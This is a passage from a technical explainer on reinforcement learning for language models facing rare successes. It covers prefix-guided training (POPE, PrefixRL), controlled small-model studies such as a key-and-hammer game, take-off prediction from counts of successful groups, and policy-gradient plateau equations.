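In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) took solutions written by people or a stronger model, cut each one at several evenly spaced points, and looked for the shortest opening from which the base model succeeded at least once. If no opening worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. For one olympiad inequality, the opening defines a sum, identifies the answer as its maximum possible value, and begins to construct a sequence that gives a lower bound.

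Half of the training problems included such an opening. The model was rewarded only for what it wrote itself and never trained to reproduce the supplied text, so any improvement on the original problems had to carry over from the assisted ones.

The base model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, as in the main HAS experiment. Qu and colleagues selected 256 problems that it failed in all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. The table gives results on these problems after training, with no help in the prompt. The base model solved each easy problem in the mixtures about 30% of the time.

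| Training problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| 256 hard, with openings | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy, with openings | 14.3% | 38.9% |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy, with openings | 14.0% | 36.4% |

The first row shows that 128 failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. The base model had failed every attempt during selection, yet it solved 0.57% of attempts when Qu and colleagues tested it again. A problem with that success probability produces 128 straight failures about 48% of the time, so the filter let through many problems that were very hard but solvable. This is also why ordinary GRPO could reach 13.6% without any openings. Adding openings raised pass@1 by only about two points but pass@16 by almost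 ten, so they mainly increased the number of problems that the model could solve at all.

These scores are on training problems, so memorised answers could account for part of the improvement. On HMMT 2025, a separate mathematics competition, pass@1 rose from 29.1% to 37.8% after training with openings and to 31.0% after training on the hard problems alone, so some of what the model learned applies beyond the training problems.

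Fine-tuning the model to imitate the written solutions did much worse. Its pass@1 on the hard problems was only 2.0%, and its competition scores fell, probably because the solutions were written in a style very unlike the model's own reasoning. Qu and colleagues also tried to make the model explore more, by adding a bonus for varied output and by rewarding pass@k. Neither method made more of the hard problems solvable. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning had similarly failed on star graphs.

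### When easier problems get in the way

Adding 256 easy problems without openings lowered pass@1 on the hard problems from 13.6% to 8.2%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 2.2%. On star graphs, by contrast, adding easier problems had enabled the model to learn the hard ones.

Qu and colleagues attribute the damage to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving where it already earns rewards at the expense of everything else. Easy problems produce successes in most groups, so they supply most of the updates. Because the model uses the same weights for all problems, those updates can make success on the hard problems even less likely. Dilution may also contribute, since with 1,000 easy problems in the set, only about one problem in five is hard, and lucky successes on hard problems are less frequent.

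One experiment isolated the effect by training on just one hard problem and one easy problem. It measured relatedness by the similarity of the two texts, and matched the easy problems in difficulty. An unrelated easy problem substantially slowed learning on the hard one. A related one did less harm, although the paper describes its effect as a slight speed-up in one place and a slowdown in another. Dilution can't account for the difference between the two easy problems, because both took up the same share of training. Relatedness also mattered in the star graph and Manufactoria results. A general collection of easier mathematics problems is more like COMPR than Degree-5-Path-5.

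In the two-problem experiment, when Qu and colleagues trained on the hard problem alone, the reward often stayed at zero until one lucky success, after which the model learned the problem quickly. Yet over the full set of 256 problems, success rose gradually throughout training. Sudden jumps on individual problems can produce this gradual rise if they happen at different times, because averaging them smooths them out. The same method solves every HAS puzzle, so the model is much more likely to start solving them all at about the same time.

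### Reusing the model's own rare successes

In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 1,000 mathematics problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned for long reasoning, had failed in all 512 attempts at each. They then kept sampling from the same model until it had produced one correct answer to each problem, so they did not need solutions from people.

This shows directly that a model's true success rate can be above zero even when its measured rate is zero. The checker looks only at the final answer, so the successes do not show that the model's reasoning was sound each time.

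For their PrefixRL method, Setlur and colleagues cut each successful attempt at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and added each opening to a separate copy of the problem. They trained the model on these 3,000 assisted problems and the 1,000 originals. As in POPE, the model trained only on the text it wrote after the opening.

Partial solutions can help so much because they leave the model fewer unreliable steps to complete. In the earlier ten-step example, the model has a one-in-four chance at each step and solves the problem about once in a million attempts. With the first eight steps provided, it succeeds once in 16 attempts. Once training has made the last two steps reliable, the model needs only the first six to succeed at the same rate. When it can reliably finish from the first four steps, it solves the full problem once in 256 attempts, which is often enough for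 ordinary training to work. Setlur and colleagues prove a related worst-case result that on some tasks, the number of samples ordinary reinforcement learning needs grows exponentially with the length of the solution, while the number needed to learn backwards from the end grows only polynomially.

The example assumes that a model which has learned to finish a solution from a supplied opening can also finish one from an opening it writes itself. Setlur and colleagues tested this by training a model only on problems with supplied openings. Success improved first at opening lengths close to those in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually on the original problems, which have no opening. When the model trained only on very long openings, success on the original problems took much longer to improve, but the improvement was measurable after 800 steps.

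Qu and colleagues propose that the skill carries over because the model often revisits earlier steps, and so practises parts of the solution that it would later have to produce alone. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or mentioning anything in the opening. It then solved more of the assisted problems but did worse on the originals, as their explanation predicts.

The model also did more than copy the supplied method. On one of the problems that Setlur and colleagues studied closely, many of the openings used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the model's continuations mentioned it. That share fell steadily during training. Training instead amplified a different approach, which the model had initially used in under 2% of continuations, and the same shift occurred in attempts without an opening.

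Relatedness also mattered when the opening was a complete solution to a different problem. When the two problems were related, training on the first with the second's solution in the prompt brought pass@4 to 63% on the first and 60% on the second, although the model had never trained to solve the second. Ordinary training on the first problem alone brought pass@4 to only 18%. When the problems were unrelated, adding the solution gave no benefit over ordinary training.

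In the main experiment, PrefixRL's final accuracy on the original training problems was more than 45 percentage points higher than that of the strongest alternative, and over three times as high, with the same amount of computing. That alternative fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers before ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same reward with about half the computing, including the computing used to find the first correct answers. With Qwen3-4B, its final advantage was 30 points. The number of problems solved within 32 attempts grew steadily under PrefixRL, with no sudden jump. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved a narrow group of problems, probably those with early lucky successes, and made little progress on the rest.

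### Problems that the model writes for itself

PrefixRL still needs one correct answer to each problem, and easier problems normally come from a person who understands the task. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (2026) describes a system that tries to avoid both requirements by using two copies of one model. The teacher copy writes practice problems, and the student copy trains on them. The teacher earns a reward when the student improves on a small set of hard mathematics problems that the base model had solved in 0 of 128 attempts.

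The practice problems helped the student make progress on the hard problems. Whether a practice problem was well posed mattered more than whether the teacher's answer to it was correct. A model can therefore write useful practice problems for a hard problem that it cannot yet solve.

The teacher has a zero-reward problem too, since it gets no reward until some of its practice problems lead the student to a success on the hard set. But its reward measures whether practice on one problem improves performance on another, which the difficulty ratings of REGEX and COMPR did not. A teacher that wrote COMPR puzzles for a student stuck on HAS would get almost no reward, however well the student learned to solve them.

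## Small models whose training data are fully known

When a Qwen or Llama model fails a task 128 times in a row, outsiders can only put an upper limit on its success probability. They cannot search its training text to check whether it contained the solution. Some researchers avoid this problem by writing the entire pretraining corpus themselves and training a small model on it from scratch. They decide how often the corpus contains a behaviour, and the model tends to produce that behaviour at about the same rate.

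Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, show how closely a model can follow its training data. They trained a model to find the parity of 50 bits, a yes-or-no property that depends on every bit. A quarter of the training examples worked through the bits one at a time, and the rest gave only the answer. The trained model likewise worked through the bits in a quarter of its sampled attempts, reaching the right answer, and guessed in the rest. When the researchers made it always choose the most probable next token, it never wrote out the steps, so its accuracy stayed at 50% even though it could already solve the task. Reinforcement learning then raised that accuracy to 100% almost immediately.

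A few samples would have revealed that skill. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, whose all-or-nothing runs appeared earlier, studied much rarer behaviour. Their models took the right action so seldom that sampling would almost never have found it, but the researchers could calculate how often it happened.

### A key that sometimes jams

In their text game, one to three obstacles block the exit of a room, and two tools lie beside each obstacle. A locked chest might come with a key and a hammer. On a normal chest, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. On a changed chest, the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so when the key fails, the player can't tell from the message whether the chest is normal or changed.

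If a share $v$ of the chests has changed, the probability that this chest is one of them after $k$ failures of the key is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{v}{v + (1-v)\,0.2^k}$$

With $v$ at 5%, this is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the player has time for only one more try after one failure, the key would win 63% of the time and the hammer 21%. After two failures, the key would win only 35% of the time and the hammer 57%, so the player should switch to the hammer.

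Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues generated nine million games for each corpus. The games contained 39 rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool, and the researchers kept nine for testing. A scripted player chose the hammer with probability $\pi(k)$ after $k$ failures. Models with 10.7 million parameters learned these probabilities almost exactly, choosing the hammer 56% of the time after two failures. Reinforcement learning then made them more decisive, raising the share to 77% after two failures and lowering it from 22% to 10% after one, when the key is still the better choice.

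To make the right switch rare, they let a second scripted player play most of the games. This player kept using the key until it had failed four times, which is too late to help in the reinforcement-learning problems. By varying the mixture, they produced seven kinds of corpus, in which the switch after two failures ranged from one decision in 23 to one in 23,000. Using the hammer was rare only at that point in the game, because it was the usual tool for another obstacle.

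The game lists the valid actions at each turn, so Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could calculate each one's probability under a model without waiting for it to occur. Sampling would have been much less informative, because a model that switches once in 232 decisions and one that switches once in 23,000 could both easily score zero in 128 tries.

### All nine rules or none

Each reinforcement-learning problem was a single obstacle, with a 5% chance that its rule had changed. The model earned a reward of 1 if it left the room within a limit of four to seven moves. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used GRPO without a penalty for drifting from the base model and without dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. A standard run had 200 steps of 512 attempts. They trained ten base models at each of the seven levels of rarity, once each with groups of 4, 16 and 64 attempts, for 210 runs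 in total.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues counted a rule as learned if the model's probability of switching after two or three failures rose by more than five percentage points, beyond measurement noise. The models learned no rules in 138 runs, all nine in 53, and some but not all in only 19. They say a run "takes off" if the model learns more than half of the rules.

The model probably learns the nine rules together because the same habit of trying the other tool when the usual one fails works for all of them. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points, so it must have carried the habit over from other obstacles. Something similar may have happened with the HAS puzzles, which also share a method.

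When the switch appeared in one decision out of 23, 21 of 30 runs took off. At about one in 115, 10 of 30 did. At one in 232 or rarer, none of the 90 runs took off, and training cut the small probability the models gave to the right switch by between a quarter and a half. Most chests were normal, so most rewards went to attempts that kept using the key, and groups in which every attempt failed did nothing to offset this. A model can therefore be getting worse, or slowly improving, while its success curve stays flat.

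These results compare the end of each run with its start, so they show whether the model learned to switch but not how abruptly.

### Counting successful groups

Near the boundary, two runs with the same settings could end in opposite ways. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues looked for a number that would predict the odds before training, and settled on the expected number of successful groups. Let $q_i$ be the probability that one attempt by the base model at problem $i$ switches after two or three failures and wins. If each problem comes up $r$ times with $N$ attempts in a group, the expected number is

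$$D = \sum_i r\left[1 - (1-q_i)^N\right]$$

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one attempt in the group wins by switching. It is the same formula as pass@$N$, except that wins with the key do not count. The sum is over all the different problems in the run.

They then fitted a curve to 400 runs:

$$P(\text{take-off}) = 1 - \exp\left(-\exp(-5.75 + 3.47\log_{10} D)\right)$$

About 10 expected successful groups give a 10% chance of take-off, 35 give an even chance, and 80 give about 90%.

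This example shows why the count depends on group size. Picking up both tools and leaving the room takes three moves, so a player who uses the key twice and then the hammer needs six. Switching can therefore win only when the obstacle has been changed and the limit is six or seven moves, which is the case in one problem in 40. Suppose the base model wins by switching in 5% of its attempts at those problems, which is roughly the rate that training on the corpus with the most frequent switch would produce. The table divides the standard budget of 102,400 attempts into groups of different sizes, and its last column gives the actual results for that corpus.

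| Group size | Problems where the switch can win | Chance that a group succeeds | Expected successful groups | Predicted chance of take-off | Runs that took off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 640 | 19% | 119 | 99% | 9 of 10 |
| 16 | 160 | 56% | 90 | 94% | 9 of 10 |
| 64 | 40 | 96% | 38 | 54% | 3 of 10 |
| 256 | 10 | almost 100% | 10 | 10% | 1 of 10 |

The expected number of wins is 128 in every row, so it can't explain why large groups do worse. With groups of 256, most of the wins fall in the same few groups. A second win in a group adds little, because the first already gives GRPO a contrast between switching and failing.

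Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested whether large groups do worse because the model sees fewer different problems. They kept the same 400 problems and groups of 256 but showed each problem eight times. All ten runs took off, compared with one in ten when each problem appeared once. Repeating the problems also meant eight times as many attempts and more training steps. In a separate check, spreading 1,600 problems over four times as many steps made no difference, with six of ten runs taking off either way.

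### Rare for a given budget

The same count suggests that the 90 failed runs may have been too short. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues returned to the corpus with the switch in one decision out of 232, where no run had taken off, and trained new runs with four or eight times the normal budget. Of these 20 runs, 15 took off, and the formula had predicted 15.1.

The standard runs failed because they had too few successes to overcome the pull of the key. A researcher who had seen only those runs could reasonably have concluded that reinforcement learning could not find the switch. For a switch ten times rarer still, the formula gives an even chance at about 40 times the normal budget, but no run tested this.

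*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that may have the same explanation. The researchers rewarded ordinary pretrained models for producing an exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it in about 3.5% of attempts, learned to do so after a plateau of 40 steps. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned. The researchers describe this as a strict threshold on the initial probability. But a rate of 0.5% should produce successes fairly regularly in a long run, so more training might have been enough. The two models also differ in size and generation, which makes it harder to attribute the different outcomes to their initial probabilities.

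In the key-and-hammer game, repeating problems helped even more than the formula predicts. With groups of four and a fixed total number of groups, the formula predicted that about six in ten runs would take off, regardless of repetition. In fact, 6, 6, 8, 10 and 10 out of ten took off when each problem appeared 1, 4, 8, 32 and 64 times, respectively. The formula uses the base model's success probability throughout the run, but practice raises that probability. After 100 steps, the chance of a winning switch had grown six-fold on problems the model had seen eight times and 2.5-fold on new problems, so the model was not just memorising.

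Restarting had the opposite effect. One long run took off for nine of ten seeds. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues split the same budget into two, four or eight runs, each restarted from the base model, at least one run took off for only seven, five and three seeds, respectively.

The fitted curve can help explain this. It is approximately equal to

$$P(\text{take-off}) = 1 - \exp(-0.0032\,D^{1.5})$$

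An exponent of 1.5 suggests that successes build on each other within a run, so restarting loses that progress. If each successful group had its own small, independent chance of starting a take-off, the exponent would be 1, and dividing the budget among several runs would not make a take-off less likely. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues continued training from runs that had not taken off, 21 of 30 succeeded. This is a good reason to extend a flat run before starting over, at least in this game.

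### Limits of the count

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues compared 910 runs under the original training recipe and twelve variations of it. In every setting, the number of groups predicted take-off better than the number of attempts or distinct problems did. Runs with lower learning rates or a simpler optimizer needed two to three times as many groups to take off. Models with 1.3 million and 85 million parameters needed about as many as the standard model.

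Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, required about 1.5 times as many successful groups. This is surprising because the division helped with the hardest problems in Bay and Yearick's simulation. One possible reason is that it also enlarges the updates from groups in which nearly every attempt succeeds. In this game, many of those successes come from using the key, so the division may strengthen that habit, which the model has to overcome.

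Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues emphasise that the threshold of 35 groups is specific to this game and training recipe. When they left lower learning rates or new model sizes out of their combined fit, it could not predict those results. They tested only GRPO, on one kind of decision, in an artificial language of 108 words and symbols. They also wanted to run the experiment on a real seven-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, but could not. It won only 60% of normal games, mostly because its replies were not valid actions.

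The number 35 therefore can't be assumed to hold for Manufactoria, where the 80 or so successes estimated earlier for a 450-step run could be plenty or far too few. The formula also requires the base model's success probability, which a score of zero doesn't provide. More generally, a failed run is weak evidence about whether a behaviour is learnable unless one knows roughly how many successful groups it had.

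### When several behaviours already succeed

In the key-and-hammer game, the right action competes with a more common one. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar competition in mathematics, between behaviours that were all frequent enough to see. The researchers pretrained models with 150 million and one billion parameters on public mathematical text and up to three collections of solved problems. TinyGSM solutions are short Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 places code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language, so the format of an answer shows which collection the model is imitating.

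Zhao and colleagues then trained the models on grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, mostly with PPO, and rewarded only correct final answers. The models soon used one format almost exclusively. In one experiment, a small model began with 28% of its answers in the TinyGSM format and 62% in the OpenMathInstruct1 format. Within one pass through the training problems, nearly all its answers were in the TinyGSM format, and its accuracy rose most during this shift.

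Reinforcement learning usually amplified the more accurate format, but not always. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the base model used the formats in similar proportions as before, and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. Yet reinforcement learning shifted it to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and its accuracy fell. The billion-parameter models shifted to formats other than TinyGSM. One of them ended up using ordinary language, which had been its least common format and not its most accurate. So even with a known corpus and measured starting rates, it can be hard to predict which behaviour reinforcement learning will amplify.

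Pass@64 fell slightly in the main experiment even as accuracy on single attempts rose. The models became more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes, and lost some variety. This fits the amplification reading well. But these models earned rewards from the start, so the experiment can't show what happens when the right behaviour is too rare to see. A change of format is also a weaker test than a new way of solving a problem. The billion-parameter models did show some improvement beyond format, since they also did better on MATH-500, a harder test set they had not trained on, where one rose from 33.4% to 43.6%.

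### Problems just beyond the pretraining range

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied the difficulty of the problems instead. They generated arithmetic word problems and set how many operations, such as additions or multiplications, each solution required. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on ten billion tokens of problems with two to ten operations. In their evaluations, they counted an answer as correct only if every required step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

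From the same base model, they ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. The results depended strongly on the range:

| Operations in the GRPO problems | Relation to pretraining | Reward during GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | already covered | levelled off |
| 9–12 | partly beyond it | rose substantially |
| 11–14 | just beyond it | rose substantially |
| 17–20 | far beyond it | levelled off |

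On problems with up to ten operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, which was already near its maximum. Training on 11 to 14 operations improved pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points on harder problems, and the gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved in 128 attempts. Zhang and colleagues describe problems that a model usually fails but sometimes solves as being at its "edge of competence". They recommend training on these problems, selecting those with low pass@1 but a pass@$k$ above zero, and testing again as the model improves.

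Zhang and colleagues' results fit the successful-group count. At 11 to 14 operations, the base model succeeded often enough to give GRPO something to reinforce, and what the model learned there also helped on longer problems. At 17 to 20, successful groups would have been very rare. Zhang and colleagues treat these problems as out of reach, but they gave every range the same training budget of a few hundred steps at most. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' models also failed to learn a switch at the normal budget, but learned it with a larger one. A much longer run at 17 to 20 operations might likewise have led to learning.

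In a second set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested how much a model must have seen of a setting before reinforcement learning can help there. Most of the pretraining problems were about animals in zoos and had up to 20 operations. The rest were about teachers and schools and had only two operations. They then ran GRPO on an equal mixture of both settings at every difficulty. When school problems made up none or 0.1% of pretraining, the model did not learn to solve the harder ones. When they made up 1%, it learned to solve school problems with as many as 20 operations, although it had seen only two-operation ones in pretraining.

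In another experiment, school problems were again only 0.1% of the corpus but covered the full range of difficulty. The model then improved on them even when GRPO used only zoo problems. The 1% threshold is therefore not general, because the content of the examples mattered as well as their number.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, reached a similar conclusion about a behaviour absent from their pretraining corpus. They pretrained a model to rewrite strings of letters by applying one rule at a time. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model needs two steps to turn "bae" into "a". Some of the reinforcement-learning problems were too long to solve this way within the limit on answer length, so the model had to combine steps. On the two hardest sets of test problems, the base model solved none in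 1,024 attempts at each problem. After GRPO that rewarded only the final symbol, it solved some within 16 attempts.

Valid combined steps began to increase around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. The model learned to combine shortening steps when the pretraining corpus often contained several in a row, but mostly did not when Abdulsalam and colleagues scattered about the same total number of them among other steps.

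## How amplifying rare successes produces a plateau and a jump

Amplification alone can produce a success curve that stays flat for hundreds of steps and then shoots up, without any sudden discovery. A model with only two possible answers shows why, and its equations predict how the length of the plateau depends on the starting success probability.

### A model with two possible answers

Suppose that a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and wrongly otherwise. The reward is 1 or 0, so the average reward is also $p$. One adjustable number, $\theta$, controls the choice:

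$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

This is the two-answer case of softmax, the function language models use to turn scores into probabilities. The model is right half the time when $\theta$ is 0 and about once in a thousand attempts when $\theta$ is −6.9.

The plain policy gradient, the simplest relative of GRPO, changes $\theta$ in proportion to how much a small increase would improve the average reward. That is the slope of the function above, $p(1-p)$. With $t$ for training time and $\eta$ for the learning rate,

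$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \eta\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \eta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) uses the same gradient for any number of answers, each with its own score. With two answers, its version runs twice as fast, but rescaling $\eta$ can remove this difference.

While the success probability $p$ is small, it grows at a rate close to $\eta p^2$. The rate depends on the square of $p$ because the number of successes is proportional to $p$, and each success raises $p$ by roughly the same percentage. A model that succeeds ten times as often therefore increases its success probability about a hundred times as fast.

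Solving the equation gives the time needed to get from a starting probability $p_0$ to 50%:

$$T = \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right] \approx \frac{1}{\eta\,p_0}$$

For $p_0 = 0.001$, this is about $1{,}013/\eta$, and the model spends about 99% of that time below 10% success. The table shows the same curve with a learning rate chosen so that success reaches 10% at step 450, roughly the length of the HAS plateau.

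| Training step | Success probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 226 | 0.2% |
| 339 | 0.4% |
| 407 | 1% |
| 450 | 10% |
| 456 | 50% |
| 462 | 90% |

The true starting probability on HAS is unknown, so this example is an illustration, not a fit. It shows that a plateau of 450 steps followed by a rise of 12 steps needs no special event at step 450. The success rate takes half the plateau to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. On a logarithmic axis, steady percentage growth would be a straight line, but this curve still bends upward near the end.

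### The same curve after a real discovery

The growth equation depends only on the current value of $p$, not on how the model reached it. In a second run, the model could have no chance of success until step 407, when it finds a new procedure that works 1% of the time. From that step on, its curve would be identical to the one in the table. Before that step, the two curves would differ by less than one percentage point, too little to see on a plot.

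So the shape of a curve cannot show whether the model discovered something, but counting successes could distinguish these two runs. With 768 rollouts per step, the run that starts at 0.1% would produce about 800 correct rollouts in its first 407 steps, while the other would produce none. A developer who saves every correct rollout can count them afterwards and check whether the early ones use the same method as the later ones.

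Under the growth equation, each tenfold increase in a small $p$ takes about the same number of successes, but collecting them takes ten times as long when successes are ten times rarer. The number of successes can therefore be a better guide to take-off than the number of steps. This fits the finding that the expected number of successful groups predicted take-off in the key-and-hammer game.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

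GRPO gives rare successes more weight because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a very large group, Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes the advantages as functions of $p$: $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct answer and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. At one success per thousand attempts, these are +31.6 and −0.03. In the two-answer model, the growth equation becomes

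$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)^{1.5}$$

and the time from $p_0$ to 50% is about $2/(\eta\sqrt{p_0})$. From $p_0 = 0.001$ this comes to $63/\eta$, and the model spends about 92% of it below 10%. The plateau is less extreme than before. If success again reached 10% at step 450, the rise from 10% to 90% would take 83 steps instead of 12.

This version assumes that every group is large enough to contain successes in the right proportion. A group of 16 can't contain a thousandth of a success. Usually it contains none, and its update is zero. When $p$ is far below $1/N$, where $N$ is the group size, a group has one success with probability of about $Np$, and the standard deviation of its rewards is then $\sqrt{N-1}/N$. Multiplying the two gives an average update of $p\sqrt{N-1}$, so

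$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx \eta\,\sqrt{N-1}\;p^2$$

With groups of 16, growth is again proportional to the square of the success probability while successes are rare. It is about 3.9 times as fast as under the plain policy gradient, but a starting probability ten times lower still makes the plateau about ten times longer. The next table gives the time to reach 50% success, in units of $1/\eta$.

| Starting probability | Plain policy gradient | GRPO, groups of 16 | GRPO, very large groups |
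|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 108 | 33 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,013 | about 270 | 63 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10,000 | about 2,600 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 258,000 | 2,000 |

The plain column also closely describes Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division. Developers tune the learning rate separately for each method, so comparisons within a column matter more than comparisons between columns.

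A similar calculation applies to training for pass@$k$, the approach of Walder and Karkhanis. The growth equation becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,k\,p^2(1-p)^{k+1}$$

For a very hard problem, this is the plain equation with the learning rate multiplied by $k$. The last factor shrinks quickly as $p$ rises, so training gives less weight to problems the model already solves often. Walder and Karkhanis report that their method restarts learning on hard tasks where ordinary training stalls, which is plausible when successes are rare but do occur. But in the equation, the wait still grows as $1/p_0$, which may be why rewarding pass@$k$ did not make more problems solvable in the experiments by Qu and colleagues.

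### How the starting probability limits learning

Mei, Xiao and colleagues studied these plateaus in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, before anyone trained language models this way. They simulated problems in which one answer was better than several equally bad ones. As they lowered the best answer's starting probability, $p_0$, the time before the model improved rose in proportion to $1/p_0$, as in the two-answer model. They also proved that for any learning rate up to 1, some starting points lead to a wait at least proportional to $1/p_0$. The simulations used exact gradients, with no randomness from sampling, so the plateaus came from softmax itself. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) shows that a model that starts with equal probability on all $K$ answers needs on the order of $K$ updates to leave the plateau on some problems.

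The earlier paper by Mei and colleagues guarantees that the model eventually finds the best answer, but the guarantee is too loose to predict when. After $t$ updates, the average reward is at most $1/(c^2t)$ below the best possible, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best answer has during training. If $c$ is 0.001, this bound is uninformative for the first million updates. With the same learning rate, the two-answer equation predicts 50% success after about 1,300 updates.

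These results all assume that the training program can compute the exact average update. A real run must also find its successes by sampling, and the first success takes $1/p$ rollouts on average. Theorists call the probability that a model gives to good answers its coverage. According to a summary by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) showed that the base model's coverage bounds how much exploration reinforcement learning needs, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, showed that ordinary pretraining shapes this coverage. On this view, pretraining largely determines which tasks reinforcement learning can reach on a given budget.

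Mroueh's analysis shows how much difference the cost of sampling makes. It treats training as a series of rounds. In each one, the model finds the best possible compromise between GRPO's reward and a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the reference model, whose success probability is $p_{\text{ref}}$. The success probability after round $n$ then satisfies

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)$$

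where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential is always greater than 1, so each round leaves the model with a higher success probability than the reference model. Mroueh calls this success amplification, and plots of the formula often show a sharp transition to near-perfect success.

But these transitions do not follow a long plateau. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in Mroueh's experiment, and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, the formula takes a model from one success in a million to almost certain success in a single round. This is possible because the formula assumes that every answer's probability is known exactly, which leaves out the search for a first success. With a stronger penalty, the formula can also be unstable. At $\beta = 5$, a success rate of 0.1% rises to 35% after the first round and falls to 0.15% after the second.

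### Starting from zero

If $p$ is exactly zero, the growth equations all give zero growth, and $p$ also stays at zero in Mroueh's formula. A run that happens to draw no correct rollouts also gets no help from the reward, even though its true $p$ is above zero.

Mroueh looked for this effect in a small Qwen model trained on grade-school mathematics. Average success on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, but it barely changed on selected questions where the model had started at zero. This supports the prediction only weakly. Each starting rate came from 50 samples, so a measured zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%. Training also used a very low sampling temperature, which makes unlikely answers even rarer.

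Training on other problems can still help, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose an easy problem starts at 50% success and a hard one at one in a million, and every update from the easy problem raises $\theta$ by the same amount for both. When success on the easy problem reaches 99%, its odds have grown from 1:1 to 99:1. The odds of solving the hard problem have also grown 99-fold, to about one in 10,000. With groups of 16, this shortens the remaining wait from about 258,000 units to 2,600, even if the model has never solved the hard problem.

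Partial credit can move the shared weights in the same way. The benefit depends on how much of the change carries over to the hard problem. If the hard problem's $\theta$ rises only half as much, its odds improve about tenfold instead of 99-fold. If the two problems need conflicting habits, training on the easy one can lower the success rate on the hard one, as happened with the key and the hammer.

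### Progress that an all-or-nothing score hides

Many tasks need a series of correct steps, and a pass-or-fail score hides progress on each one. If a task has $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability $q^n$. For ten steps:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of correct steps | Chance of getting all ten right |
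|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

The model improves a great deal from 50% to 80%, but most of its answers still fail. The increase from 80% to 99% raises its success rate by almost 80 percentage points.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued similarly in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger because of the choice of score, and that the same models improve smoothly when the score gives partial credit. But Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks, even with continuous scores, performance began to improve only once a model's pretraining error fell below a threshold. A practical objection is also that someone who needs a working program has little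 use for one that is nearly correct.

Reinforcement learning differs from that debate in one important way. When researchers compare finished models, a new score changes only the graph. In reinforcement learning, the score is often also the reward, so an all-or-nothing score slows down the learning itself. If a single skill, controlled by one $\theta$, determines all ten steps, the plain policy gradient gives

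$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,n^2(1-q)^2\,p^2$$

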